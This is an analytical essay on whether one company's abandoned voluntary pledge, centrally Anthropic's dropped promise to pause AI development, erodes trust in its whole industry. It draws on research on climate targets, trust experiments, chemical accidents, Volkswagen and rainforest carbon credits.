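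His argument about candor is that the first version of most things is bad, and companies will be afraid to admit mistakes if people treat every loosening of a policy as dishonorable. He wants anyone who judges such policies to ask whether a change is good on its merits, without presuming it bad or harmless. He also preferred to revise the policy early, because scrapping it at the last moment would have sent a worse signal to other companies.

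Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for having given the impression of a binding commitment. He also accepts that regulators might conclude from the revision that companies' statements about safety are not credible, or that government cannot leave safety to the companies. He considers both conclusions mostly true. His defence of the revision is unusual because he accepts that trust in self-regulation may fall and treats the fall as a correction.

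Karnofsky cites the outcry over broken commitments as a reason to make fewer of them. Mowshowitz replies that the prospect of an outcry was what gave the promise to pause its force, since no court was going to enforce it. He also doubts that the embarrassment of missing a self-imposed goal will keep a company working as hard. Mowshowitz further argues that Karnofsky's own view, that lawmakers find it easier to require what companies already do, is a reason to make more commitments. This reply is less convincing, because Karnofsky was talking about practices that companies carry out, and a company can adopt a practice without promising to keep it forever.

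Chris Painter of METR warned that without fixed thresholds, the danger may rise so gradually that no single moment causes alarm. He may be right, and Karnofsky may also be right that thresholds put pressure on the people who assess risk. One commenter, I.M.J. McInnis, objected that Anthropic treats the lack of political will for a pause as unchangeable, when its chief executive could help create that will by calling for a pause.

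Karnofsky argues more convincingly that the promise was a mistake than that breaking it did little harm. A company can be right to abandon a bad promise and still find that people believe its next one less. Habryka holds this combination of views.

Outsiders may also lose little trust because they had little to begin with. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever had the "tiniest credence" in Anthropic's policy. McInnis described the weakening as "priced in", and the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote that self-regulation "is and has always been a farce". The August 2023 poll on technology executives suggests that much of the public already felt similarly.

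This claim does not support Karnofsky's view that revision can do good. Yudkowsky lost no trust because he had expected the company to break its word. Others had not expected this, and one reader of Mowshowitz's post wrote that they had entirely stopped taking Anthropic's statements at face value. Such people may be too few to affect a national poll, but they include researchers and officials whose cooperation a future agreement would need.

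### The case that the rules decide

The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that people who share a pasture will ruin it, because each gains by grazing more animals while all share the loss. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had avoided this outcome. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), she used large studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and forests around the world to dispute the presumption that governments always manage such resources better than their users do. She also reported experiments in which simply letting people talk reduced overuse, although standard game theory predicted it would make no difference.

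Her conditions for lasting self-government, as *Beyond Markets and States* sets them out, include these:

- Everyone knows who counts as a user.
- The rules suit local conditions, and the users have a say in changing them.
- The people who monitor compliance answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences.
- Users can settle disputes cheaply and locally.
- The government recognises their right to organise.

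*Organising collective reputation* (Megyesi and Mike, 2016) argues that a shared reputation has the same structure as a shared pasture, and applies Ostrom's framework to two groups of Hungarian winemakers. If this is right, an industry with a shared reputation need not suffer the decline that Tirole describes, because its companies can protect that reputation if they can watch and punish one another.

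Punishing rule-breakers is harder for companies than for villagers. Lenox gives the example of New England lobster communities, where people cut the buoys off the traps of anyone who overfishes. But antitrust law prevents members of a trade association from jointly boycotting an offender, fines may also attract the attention of antitrust regulators, and any company that dislikes a penalty can leave. Insiders can monitor a fishery because its users mainly need to reassure one another, whereas AI companies have to reassure outsiders who cannot see what happens inside them and have little reason to rely on a monitor who answers to the industry.

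In *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006), Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski start from the needs of these outsiders. They treat a voluntary program as a club in the economist's sense, which offers its members a benefit that it can withhold from everyone else. The benefit is the program's good name, which one member can use without leaving less for the others. The main cost of membership is following the rules. For the arrangement to work, the rules must require conduct that regulators, customers and others value, and the program must catch members who take the benefit without following the rules.

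Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Green Clubs*, describe three "swords" for catching and deterring such members: outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions. Barnett and King explain that outsiders can learn something about a company from its membership only if complying costs careful companies less than the reward for membership and costs careless companies more. Without an audit, a careless company can join and ignore the rules, so its cost falls to almost nothing and membership no longer distinguishes it from a careful one. Outsiders must also be able to reward or punish companies individually, for example by buying from one and not another.

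Coverage is harder to get right. A program with more members is better known, which makes its name more valuable to each of them. But strict rules drive companies away, and membership can't show which companies are the leaders if every company has joined. *Green Clubs* (van 't Veld and Kotchen, 2010) models this as a tension between crowding, which dilutes the label as membership grows, and free riding by companies that stay out. Industry associations often want every company to join, because one that stays out can still damage the reputation they all share. A program may therefore need wide coverage if it aims to protect a whole industry, but may do better with a small membership if it aims to single out the careful companies.

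Potoski and Prakash also anticipated the kind of defection that caused the argument over Anthropic. They write that outsiders may not believe a company's declaration about its own conduct, partly because the company can go back on its word, and that a club's rules may be harder to change than one company's policy. But a club's sponsors can win a reputation for strict standards and then quietly weaken them, because reputations take time to change. To guard against this, Potoski and Prakash suggest giving outsiders a part in making the rules, requiring a large majority to change them, and submitting the program itself to outside certification. The International Organization for Standardization, for instance, adopts or changes a standard only with approval from two-thirds of the members who worked on it and three-quarters of all voting members, whereas Anthropic needed only its board's approval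 to change its policy.

Such rules can't ensure that every promise is kept. Potoski and Prakash note that some companies fail to comply because they lack the means, and heavier penalties would not help them. If Karnofsky is right that nobody could have met the higher security levels in time, an auditor would only have documented the failure sooner. Outsiders also have to be able to recognise good rules. *The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs* compared the rules of more than 400 programs and found that some had much more effective rules than others but that the differences were hard to detect. A strict program may therefore get little more credit than a lax one, at least from people who never read the rules.

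### An example with invented numbers

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how all three arguments can be right under different conditions. Suppose each company keeps its pledge with probability 0.8 in an industry where pledges bind, and with probability 0.4 in one where they don't. Outsiders don't know which kind of industry they are looking at.

Someone who thinks the two equally likely expects any given company to keep its pledge with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 60%. Then company A breaks its pledge. This had a probability of 0.2 if pledges bind and 0.6 if they don't, so by Bayes' rule the probability that pledges bind falls from 50% to

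(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 25%.

Company B has done nothing, but its expected reliability has fallen ten percentage points because of company A, to 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4, or 50%.

A skeptic who began with only a 10% belief that pledges bind gave company B a 44% chance of keeping its pledge, and a 41% chance after A's defection. As with Yudkowsky, the skeptic's trust barely changes. Someone who started at 50% and then watched two companies defect would also be down to a 10% belief that pledges bind, so a third defection would lower the chance they give the next company by only three points. A small drop can therefore mean that earlier disappointments have already caused most of the loss of trust.

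The size of the drop also depends on how strongly the defection suggests that pledges don't bind. In the example, a company is three times as likely to defect where pledges don't bind. Karnofsky would say that a responsible company is just as likely as any other to rewrite a promise that turns out badly designed. If so, the rewrite is no evidence about whether pledges bind, and company B's expected reliability stays at 60%. Mowshowitz's point about Anthropic's reputation for caution implies a larger drop. Suppose people had expected company A to keep its pledge with probability 0.95 if pledges bind, and still 0.4 if they don't. Its defection would then cut company B's expected reliability from 60% to 43%.

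Suppose an outside auditor examines company B and passes it. Good and lax auditors both pass 90% of the companies that keep their pledges, but a good auditor passes 10% of those that break them, while a lax one passes 60%.

| Initial belief that pledges bind | Company B with no audit | After a pass from a good auditor | After a pass from a lax auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% falls to 50% | 93% falls to 90% | 69% falls to 60% |
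| 10% | 44% falls to 41% | 88% falls to 86% | 54% falls to 51% |

The good auditor cuts the ten-point loss to about three, because people now have better evidence about company B than company A's behavior. A perfect auditor would eliminate the loss. The lax auditor hardly reduces it, so an audit alone is not enough. The skeptic gains even more from a good audit, since a pass doubles company B's expected reliability, from 44% to 88%.

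### Where the views part

The calculation assumes that everyone hears about the defection, sees companies A and B as the same kind of company and updates as Bayes' rule requires. Real people may do none of these things. The three views also differ about what happens once trust has fallen, which the calculation leaves out. Most of the disagreement concerns four questions of fact:

- Who notices? Mowshowitz and Habryka describe a loss of trust among people who had read the policy or talked to the staff. If hardly anyone else has heard of the pledge, the effect on public opinion will be small, whatever it does to relations among companies. Karnofsky's case also depends on whether the people who do notice treat an open revision more leniently than a hidden breach.
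- Does blame spread? On the theory of the reputation commons, outsiders mark down the whole industry. They might instead blame Anthropic alone, or even think better of its rivals by comparison.
- Does lost trust become demand for law? Karnofsky thinks that regulators could conclude that they must act, but also that they could dismiss the companies' safety proposals as cheap talk and build nothing on them. People who distrust the government as well may want neither kind of rule-maker.
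- Which rules help? Prakash and Potoski expect audits, disclosure and sanctions to protect the companies that keep their pledges. This holds only if outsiders can tell a strict program from a lax one, and if the careless companies don't simply leave.

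## Who notices an abandoned pledge, and whether open revision costs less than a quiet breach

Corporate climate targets provide the best evidence on how often outsiders notice a broken pledge, because many companies have set them and a large batch came due in 2020.

### Climate targets that fell due in 2020

In a Nature Climate Change study, Lu, Jiang and Kim (2025) followed up 1,041 companies that had set targets to cut their carbon emissions by 2020. The companies had reported the targets to CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental data from businesses and governments. The researchers looked for the outcome of each target, then searched two business news databases for coverage of it.

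| Outcome | Companies | News coverage of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Company reported meeting its target | 633 | 14 articles |
| Company reported missing its target | 88 | 3 companies |
| No outcome reported | 320 | None |

The 320 companies had stopped reporting progress or moved their targets to later dates. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of Finnair, Finland's national airline. In 2017 Finnair announced that by 2020 it would cut its carbon intensity by about 17% from 2013 levels. When 2020 came, its financial statements did not mention the target. It had set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

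Many of the companies whose targets disappeared probably missed them. The researchers examined 117 of the silent companies, all with targets to reduce their absolute emissions, and found that 63% would have missed. If those companies are typical of all 320 silent companies, about 290 of the 1,041 companies missed their targets, though only 88 reported it.

Even those 88 did little to publicize their failures. In *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, Lu, Kim and Jiang found sustainability reports for 78 of them. Only 26 of these reports acknowledged that the company had fallen short, and only 16 did so explicitly, with words like "missing". None of the 88 issued a press release. The three companies whose failures reached the news had all acknowledged them in their own reports, so journalists seem to have relied on what companies disclosed. An outsider would struggle to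 find out more. Lu told Columbia News Service that the agreement with CDP prevents the researchers from naming the companies whose targets disappeared, and CDP has removed the search function that let the public see some companies' responses.

Lu and colleagues found no significant reaction in the share prices or trading volumes of companies that missed their targets, and no significant worsening in their media sentiment or their scores from environmental rating agencies. Shareholders did not put forward significantly more environmental proposals either. But when companies first announced these targets, their media sentiment and environmental scores had improved significantly. A company that announced a target and missed it could therefore end up with a better reputation than one that never set a target, although some of the improvement may have been deserved.

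It is harder to say whether people didn't know about the failures or didn't care. The flat trading volumes suggest investors didn't know, since news that divides opinion usually makes people trade. But investors may have seen the failures coming, or thought emissions had little to do with profits. Only 88 companies failed, so the sample could also have been too small to detect a modest penalty.

People seem to care about a retreat when someone tells them about it. In October 2025, a survey asked 2,000 registered US voters about companies that pulled back from climate action under pressure from the Trump administration. In it, 71% called this "opportunistic" or "wrong" rather than "reasonable" or "necessary", according to *Consumer Attitudes on Corporate Climate Action Insights for Today's Business Environment*, from the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions (C2ES). C2ES commissioned the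 survey with another climate group, and the mention of political pressure may have made the answers harsher. The respondents also didn't have to discover a retreat themselves, which people usually fail to do.

### Broken promises between strangers

Laboratory experiments skip that step too, but they can separate the harm done by bad conduct from the extra harm done by having promised something better. In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) had 262 people, nearly all aged 19 to 22, play a game for money. In each round a player received $6 and could either keep it and end the round or pass it to a partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner then decided how much to return. The researchers simulated the partners and scripted them to return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the next five. Every player saw these choices, even those who had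 not passed the money.

Before each of the first two rounds, half the players received a handwritten note in which their partner promised to return $12. The other half received no promise but saw the same conduct. Before the third round, the partner apologised, promised to return $9 every time, did both, or sent no message, which made eight groups.

Among players who received no later message, the false promises raised the share who passed in the second round by an estimated 35 percentage points. By the third round, players with and without a promise were about equally likely to pass. When the partner then began to behave well, players who had never received a promise soon started trusting again, but many of those who had received one did not. By the sixth round the gap was 36 points. Schweitzer and colleagues estimated that about 89% of the players without a promise would eventually pass,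 compared with 52% of the deceived players. They conclude that trust never fully recovers from deception, though "never" is a projection from an experiment of seven rounds.

If trust in companies behaves in the same way, a poll taken the week after a broken pledge could miss most of the damage, because the damage is that people are slow to trust again.

A new promise before the third round raised passing by 58 points among players whom the partner had not deceived, but by only about 7 among those it had deceived. The apology made no significant difference to either group, but it was short and offered no explanation or compensation, so a better one might have worked. Deception was also more profitable only at first. Averaged over all the groups, a deceptive partner would have earned $12.10 a round in the first two rounds, compared with $8.53 for a partner that made no promise. In the next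 four rounds, the deceptive partner would have earned $3.95 a round, compared with $6.48.

Promise-breakers could regain trust more easily in the game than they usually can in life, because players kept seeing their partner's good conduct even after they stopped passing money. People who give up on a company may never learn that it has improved. On the other hand, the players were strangers with a few dollars at stake, and the partner had lied to them twice within minutes, which is more blatant than most broken corporate pledges.

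No partner in this game revised a promise openly. To do so, a partner would have had to send a note before the second round saying they would no longer return the promised $12. A player who received that note could have kept the $6. Anthropic gave this kind of notice, since its promise to pause had not yet required it to stop when the company dropped the promise. But the notice came late for people who had already relied on the promise, for example by taking a job at the company.

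### Hypocrites and people who admit exceptions

Jillian Jordan and three colleagues at Yale studied why people resent conduct more when it breaks a standard the person has professed. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017) proposes that hypocrites offend because their condemnation of others falsely suggests that they behave well themselves. The researchers tested this in five online studies, which the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes.

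In a study with 619 participants, people read about misconduct such as cheating on a take-home exam. They thought better of a character who condemned the misconduct, but only when they did not know how that character behaved. Condemning it improved a character's reputation more than directly claiming to behave well. But when people knew that a character had downloaded music illegally, they thought less of one who had condemned the practice than of one who had denied doing it.

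In the fourth study, which bears most closely on open revision, Jordan and colleagues added "honest hypocrites", who condemned an act but admitted that they sometimes committed it. Participants judged them no worse than people who did the same thing and had never criticised anyone for it. Confessing helped only when it corrected the false impression. Admitting to a different but equally serious offence did not help.

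A company that admits from the start that it may not keep its pledge might therefore lose nothing by breaking it. Anthropic's escape clause was such an admission, but it was in a footnote. People who had heard only the staff's firmer version had a false impression of the pledge until it was revised.

Other experiments make candor look much less attractive. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) reports six studies with 3,545 participants in total. Some speakers declared that it is never okay to lie, others that it is sometimes okay, and then both told equivalent lies. Participants often judged the flexible speakers more harshly, even though their conduct matched their words. In five of the studies, the gap in moral ratings ranged from about a third to about seven tenths of a standard deviation, usually considered small to moderately large in psychology.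 Participants took the absolute statement as a sign that the speaker would be honest in future, even after the speaker had lied, and even though very few participants believed that lying is never acceptable.

The two findings are compatible because Jordan's honest hypocrites still said the act was wrong, while Huppert's flexible speakers said it was sometimes right, which lowered the standard itself. Like an honest hypocrite, Anthropic's revision recommended stronger security to the whole industry while admitting that the company would not necessarily meet that standard alone. But it also argued that pausing alone could be wrong, which is closer to saying that lying is sometimes okay. If people judge companies as they judge individuals, that argument may have damaged trust in Anthropic more than the admission did.

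That conclusion is tentative because these studies are about individuals and private morals. The experiments also leave out a company's option to say nothing and hope that nobody finds out. Suppose a quiet breach does a company no harm unless the press reports it. In the emissions study, the press reported 3 failures out of 88. At that rate, an exposed breach would have to do about 29 times as much damage as an open revision before openness became the less harmful choice for the company on average. Nothing in the experiments suggests a difference that large. AI companies probably face a higher risk of exposure, because there are fewer of them and more people are watching. If the risk were one in four, an exposed breach would need to do only four times as much damage. Karnofsky's worry that harsh reactions will discourage companies from admitting mistakes therefore looks reasonable, but the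 same arithmetic is also a reason to make quiet breaches easier to detect.

### Experiments on companies

Several experiments have tested how people react when a company's words and conduct differ. In *What to say and what to do*, Jung, Bhaduri and Ha-Brookshire (2020) showed 548 US consumers a company whose mission statement either included sustainability or didn't, and varied how well the company behaved. People saw less hypocrisy in companies with clearly stated goals, and even less when the company's conduct matched its statement. Those who saw hypocrisy trusted the company less.

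*Making Green Stuff?* comes closer to comparing a broken pledge with no pledge. It describes an experiment in which consumers assessed sellers of perfume or detergent, including a polluting company that made green claims and another that stayed silent. Consumers judged the greenwashing company's environmental performance to be between that of the green companies and that of the silent polluter, so the false claim still earned some credit, as the climate targets did.

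Exposure can take away the credit a company gains from its claims. *Debunking the corporate paint shop* reports an experiment in which 657 British participants saw an Instagram advertisement where a fictional clothing company boasted of its record on the environment, gender equality or child labor. Half then read a correction, which reversed the advertisement's effect and left them with negative attitudes to the brand.

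These experiments test false or exaggerated claims about what a company does now, so none of them fits the question about AI pledges. A company that drops a pledge may have described its intentions truthfully when it made it. No experiment seems to compare a company that withdrew a promise with an otherwise identical company that never made one. Researchers could run one without much difficulty by describing the same AI company to four randomly assigned groups. The first group would read that the company had never promised to pause, the second that it still promised to, the third that it had publicly withdrawn the promise and given its reasons, and the fourth that it had ignored the promise and a journalist found out. Each group would then say how much it trusted the company, and how much it trusted AI companies in general to set their own rules.

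### Anthropic in the last week of February 2026

The week Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it was also refusing the Pentagon's terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It gave up a $200 million contract, and OpenAI then made its own agreement with the Pentagon. Digiday's *In graphic detail* collected figures on what followed.

On 30 January, Anthropic's chatbot Claude ranked 131st among free apps in Apple's US store. It spent most of February in the top 20. Over the weekend of 28 February and 1 March, just after news of OpenAI's deal, it rose to first place, moving ChatGPT to second. Claude had about 185,500 US downloads on 1 March, 69% more than the day before. ChatGPT still had more downloads, about 312,200, but its growth was under 4%, and the number of Americans deleting the app had jumped after the deal.

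The company Pulsar scored how positively people talked about Anthropic and OpenAI between 20 February and 4 March. Anthropic's score rose from 61.2 to 63.9 out of 100, while OpenAI's fell from 55.5 to 49.3. The gap between them widened by 8.9 points, and more than two thirds of that came from the fall in OpenAI's score.

Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) polled 1,976 US adults on 25 February, the day after the revision. It found that 56% had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about the company's public dispute with the Pentagon, and only 12% had heard a lot. More people probably heard about the dispute over the following weekend. Still, fewer people are likely to have heard that the company had rewritten a long technical document.

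Two thirds of respondents thought that technology companies have a responsibility to restrict how customers use their products, even if the government disagrees, and 53% would let AI companies ban uses such as domestic surveillance. But only 14% trusted AI companies most to make decisions about AI, the same share as chose the military, while 22% chose an independent review board. The published results don't cover the pause pledge, so they can't show what people thought of its removal.

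It would be easy to conclude from the app charts, and from Anthropic's high place in the Axios reputation ranking that May, that dropping the pledge did the company no harm. But the figures combine at least four influences:

- the dropped pledge, which should have lowered trust among people who knew of it;
- the refusal, which many people admired;
- OpenAI's deal, which sent some of its users looking for an alternative;
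- Claude's existing growth, which had already taken it into the top 20 before the weekend of the deal.

Nobody can work out the pledge's effect from the total without knowing the other three effects. The few days between the revision and OpenAI's deal don't isolate it either, because the dispute was already prominent enough for pollsters to ask about it. Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI would normally remove industry-wide influences, but OpenAI was central to the same controversy.

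The refusal may also have changed how people judged the revision. Anyone who knew about both had just seen Anthropic give up a large contract to keep one set of limits. They might have decided that the company keeps the promises it considers important, and judged the revision more kindly than they would have without the refusal. In that case, even a survey that asked directly about the pledge would have underestimated how much trust another company would lose by making a similar revision.

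App downloads are also a poor measure of trust. Someone can install Claude to protest against OpenAI, or out of curiosity, without any view on whether Anthropic should write its own safety rules. The episode does rule out a public backlash large enough to outweigh everything else that week, but not a smaller loss of trust.

### People who read the policy

Researchers, employees and policymakers could have reacted strongly without affecting these figures. If one American adult in 10,000 had read Anthropic's policy, that would be more than 25,000 people, but a poll of 1,976 adults would most likely include none of them.

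Their situation resembles the trust game more closely than the public's does. Some relied on direct assurances from Anthropic's staff when making decisions, and they will see what the company does next. If they feel deceived, the experiment suggests that new promises will do little to regain their trust, and that a long run of good conduct will do more, though perhaps not enough. Mowshowitz is asking for such conduct when he offers to admit he was wrong if the company makes a costly pause. People who see the revision as an honest change of mind have less to forgive.

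Employees may react differently from outside researchers. Those who joined because of the pledge gave up other jobs for it, so they had more reason to feel let down. But they also knew more about why the old policy was failing, and they have friends at the company and a financial stake in it. The employees who commented publicly mostly defended the revision, while admitting that colleagues had oversold the old policy. Their comments are weak evidence of what the rest think, since people who are angry with their employer often keep quiet or leave.

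Policymakers need to decide whether to accept a pledge in place of a law, and they have staff who can read the documents. A legislator could think well of Anthropic for standing up to the Pentagon and still conclude that a promise the company can rewrite is no substitute for a law. Nobody appears to have surveyed legislators or officials before and after the revision, so we don't know how many drew that conclusion.

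Even people who assess companies for a living may not react to a missed pledge. Environmental rating agencies did not significantly lower the scores of companies that missed their 2020 targets. Unlike the agencies, Anthropic's critics could compare old and new versions of the policy line by line, and many had argued about the promise for years. A company with vaguer promises and poorer records of them might have dropped the same commitment and drawn very little criticism.

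## Whether one firm's failure damages the firms around it

When one company fails, investors often mark down its competitors too. Barnett and King list several cases from earlier research. When a drug maker recalled a product, a portfolio of shares in 50 rivals fell by 1%. After the deadly tampering with Tylenol in 1982, makers of over-the-counter medicines lost $4.06 billion. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall, even though it might have gained some of their customers.

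### How an event study works

Researchers get figures like these from event studies, which estimate how much of a share's movement a piece of news caused. Barnett and King used one to measure how accidents at chemical plants affected other chemical companies. It has four steps:

1. Estimate how each company's shares normally move with the stock market. Barnett and King used the 254 trading days before each accident and the formula R = a + bM + e. R is the share's return on a given day, M is the market's return, and e is whatever the formula can't explain. The numbers a and b describe the share's usual behaviour.
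2. For each day after the accident, put the market's actual return into the formula. The result, a + bM, is the share's expected return.
3. Subtract the expected return from the actual one. The difference is the abnormal return.
4. Add up the abnormal returns over the days after the accident. The total is the cumulative abnormal return.

Suppose a is zero and b is 1.2, so the share usually rises by 1.2% when the market rises by 1%. The day after an accident at another company, the market rises by 0.5%, which gives an expected return of 0.6%. The share falls by 0.4% instead, so its abnormal return is −1.0%. If the abnormal returns over the next four days are −0.3%, 0.1%, −0.2% and zero, the accident has cost shareholders about 1.4% of the value of their shares.

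Barnett and King stopped measuring the effect after five days because most of it had appeared by then. A shorter period can miss facts that emerge slowly, as the death toll at Bhopal did, and over a longer one unrelated news can affect the result. The method suits accidents because they are unplanned, but a company chooses when to rewrite a pledge, and investors may hear about the change beforehand.

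### Ninety-two chemical accidents

Barnett and King searched newspapers from 1980 to 2000 for fires, explosions, leaks and spills at chemical plants and refineries. They found 359 possible accidents and could establish the date, size, place and company for 123. They excluded 15 that hurt nobody, 15 that coincided with other company news, and Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each of the remaining 92, they measured the five-day reaction of other listed companies with chemical operations. The sample covered 735 companies and produced 30,751 pairs, each matching a company with another company's accident.

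A company that had an accident lost about 1% of its value on average, and more if an employee died. The loss to other companies with a plant in the same branch of the industry depended on the period:

| Period | Average loss to other companies in the same branch |
|---|---|
| 1980 to the Bhopal disaster in December 1984 | About 0.3% |
| Bhopal to the launch of Responsible Care in 1989 | About 1.1% |
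| 1990 to 2000 | Negligible |

In the years just after Bhopal, an accident at one company lowered its competitors' value by about the same percentage that accidents across the whole two decades lowered the value of the companies that had them. Insurers also treated companies alike. One broker said Bhopal had given underwriters "an excuse to say no" to anything involving chemicals, including operations that posed no danger to the public.

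To check whether the later decline meant that investors were forgetting Bhopal, Barnett and King added the time since the disaster to their model. It made no significant difference. The decline did depend on whether the company that had the accident belonged to the American Chemistry Council. Before Responsible Care, an accident at a member did more damage to other companies than an accident at a non-member, by about 0.8 percentage points. After the program began, that extra damage disappeared.

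Members of Responsible Care were no better shielded than non-members when another company had an accident. Barnett and King compare the program to a wall that contains each member's own troubles but doesn't keep out those of other companies. A company that never joined could get the same protection for free.

This fits poorly with Prakash and Potoski's club theory, in which members get a benefit that outsiders can't. But the theory relies on audits, and Responsible Care did not require outside verification in those years.

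### How much the share prices can show

The models explain only 1 to 2% of the variation in share returns. Barnett and King expected this because much other news moves share prices. The low figure does not make the average effect wrong, but it means nobody could have seen the effect in one company's shares. The standard deviation of the five-day returns was 9.8 percentage points, almost nine times the average loss in the worst period.

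The small number of accidents is a more serious weakness. The more than 30,000 accident-company pairs are not independent, because each accident contributes some 330 companies over the same five days. Anything else that depressed chemical shares that week would affect hundreds of pairs. Only about 4% of the pairs date from before Bhopal, which probably means about four accidents. The rise from 0.3% to 1.1% is plausible and fits what managers said at the time, but its size is uncertain.

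Investors are also an imperfect substitute for the public. They may have worried less after 1989 because they expected a better-organised industry to lobby more effectively against new rules. Barnett and King consider both this explanation and better communication, but they did not measure how much the members communicated, so their evidence for the communication explanation is indirect.

Barnett and King treat an accident as possible evidence of bad management decisions, such as spending too little on safety, and a broken pledge can be the same kind of evidence. But an explosion at one plant is also evidence about every plant that uses the same process, whereas one company's decision to drop a promise is evidence about its competitors only if they are under similar pressure. Anthropic's explanation, that it would lose too much by stopping while others continued, describes a pressure on the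 whole industry, so it may have given people more reason to doubt other companies' pledges than an admission of purely internal trouble would have.

### Calm without better conduct

The spillovers disappeared even though, in the studies that Barnett and King cite, members of Responsible Care did not reduce pollution faster than non-members. Barnett and King suggest that outreach ended the spillovers. Companies gave thousands of plant tours, the association spent millions on advertising, and staff coordinated the response to accidents from what one official called a "war room". A city manager who had toured an Exxon plant said, "I don't harbor the fears that I had."

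That might be good news. People who already know what happens inside a plant learn less from an accident there, and the city manager had seen precautions he hadn't known about. If people had been overestimating the danger, the tours made their beliefs more accurate. Pollution figures can't rule this out, because a plant can emit as much as ever and still be less likely to explode.

It might also be bad news, because fear of public anger was one of the industry's main reasons to improve. A program that removes the anger but leaves the hazard in place takes away that reason. Share prices would look the same whether or not the hazard had fallen. Barnett and King suggest that researchers who called such programs failures had mistaken their purpose, which may have been to manage relations with outsiders. That would be a success for the companies, but a legislator who accepted the program as a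 substitute for regulation would have got much less than expected. Similarly, a quiet year after AI companies publish safety reports would not show that their models had become safer.

### Volkswagen and the other German carmakers

Car buyers are closer to the general public than investors are. In *Firms and Collective Reputation*, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) used the exposure of Volkswagen's emissions cheating to test whether American buyers also turned against other German carmakers, which regulators had not accused at the time. They first used difference-in-differences, which compares the change at companies that might have suffered with the change over the same period at companies that should not have, so that anything affecting the whole market, such as fuel prices, cancels out. They also used a demand model, which infers from purchases how much buyers value different cars.

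Bachmann and colleagues estimate that the scandal reduced the value buyers placed on the other German companies' cars by an average of $2,057 and cut those companies' annual sales by 34.6%. The percentage compares the companies' actual sales with what they would have sold without the scandal, not with their earlier sales.

In an earlier working paper, Bachmann and colleagues put the loss at about 105,000 vehicles worth $5.2 billion, across BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart. Of the three influences they separated, damage to the companies' reputation was the largest. A general move away from diesel cars added to the losses, and buyers who left Volkswagen for another German brand made up for only part of them.

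The direction of the result is more certain than its size, which depends on assumptions about what people would have bought without the scandal. It is also unclear how unfair the buyers were being, since someone who learned that Volkswagen had cheated might reasonably have wondered whether other German diesels passed their tests honestly. Still, the losses were large for companies connected to Volkswagen mainly by nationality and a reputation for engineering. American AI companies also share a nationality, as well as investors, suppliers and often former employees.

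### The rainforest credits

A carbon credit is a claim that a project has kept a tonne of carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere or removed a tonne from it. Companies buy credits to offset their emissions. Many of the most popular credits came from projects that promised to protect rainforest, called REDD+ projects. The number of credits depends on how much forest would have disappeared without the project, so a developer who exaggerates the threat can sell more credits.

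On 18 January 2023 the Guardian published an investigation of Verra, the largest certifier of these credits. *Over 90% of Rainforest Carbon Offsets By Top Provider Worthless* (Greenfield, 2023) reported that more than 90% of Verra's rainforest credits were likely to be "phantom credits". According to The Conversation's *‘Worthless’ forest carbon offsets risk exacerbating climate change* (2023), Verra called the claims "absolutely incorrect", and its chief executive stood down soon afterwards. Much of the research behind the investigation later passed peer review and appeared in Science. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work* examined 26 projects in six countries and found that most had not significantly reduced deforestation, and that the rest had reduced it by much less than they claimed.

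This case resembles a broken pledge more than a chemical accident does, because the fault lay in what sellers and certifiers had said. The market reacted within days. The price of credits from projects that protect existing forests and other natural areas fell 25% between 18 January and 9 February (S&P Global, 2024). In early February, a broker told S&P Global (2023) that there were no bids for rainforest credits. By 30 January, according to Carbon Pulse's *VCM Report* (2023), prices had fallen across the market, though the more sought-after forest credits had fallen less than standardised contracts.

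It is harder to say how far the damage spread beyond rainforests. Panizza, Tripoli and Weder di Mauro (2026), in *An Autopsy of the Voluntary Carbon Market*, fitted one trend to prices before January 2023 and another to prices afterwards, then measured the gap between them at that month. Their estimates for different kinds of credit convert to these percentages:

| Credits | Estimated price change at January 2023 |
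|---|---|
| Forestry and land use | −37% |
| All credits certified by Verra | −38% |
| American Carbon Registry, another certifier | −45% |
| Renewable energy | −43% |
| Agriculture | −48% |
| Clean Development Mechanism, an older UN scheme | No clear change |
| Technology that removes carbon from the air | No clear change |

Panizza and colleagues conclude that the fall was concentrated in the credits the investigation had attacked. Their estimates suggest that it spread further, since credits from renewable energy and agriculture lost at least as much as forest credits. But the estimates are rough. The same paper shows credits from the American Carbon Registry rising at first and falling only some months later, which doesn't fit an immediate drop of 45%. Many of the prices are themselves a data company's estimates, based partly on sales of other credits, so a fall in one part of the market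 could lower the reported prices in another.

Trading figures for the whole year have a different problem, which is that they fit two explanations. Forest Trends' *The Voluntary Carbon Market Contracted in 2023* (2024) reported that the volume of credits traded fell by 56% from 2022 to 2023. Rainforest credits lost 62% of their total value. Their average price fell by 23% and, according to Eco-Business' *Voluntary offsets market value tumbles to a third of 2021 peak*, their volume fell by 51%. Trading in the discredited credits therefore fell no more sharply than trading in the market as a whole. Either the blame had spread to all types of credit or something else was holding the whole market back.

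Several other causes contributed. The market had been shrinking since 2021, and MSCI's *March Madness* (2022) reported that prices of standardised contracts had already fallen by 20 to 30% in early 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. Developers had issued far more credits than buyers were using, and nearly 3.5 billion tonnes were unused by 2025. Forest Trends' *Resilience Dispatch #36* adds that speculators were trading less, some companies had bought too many credits earlier, and others were waiting for new quality standards.

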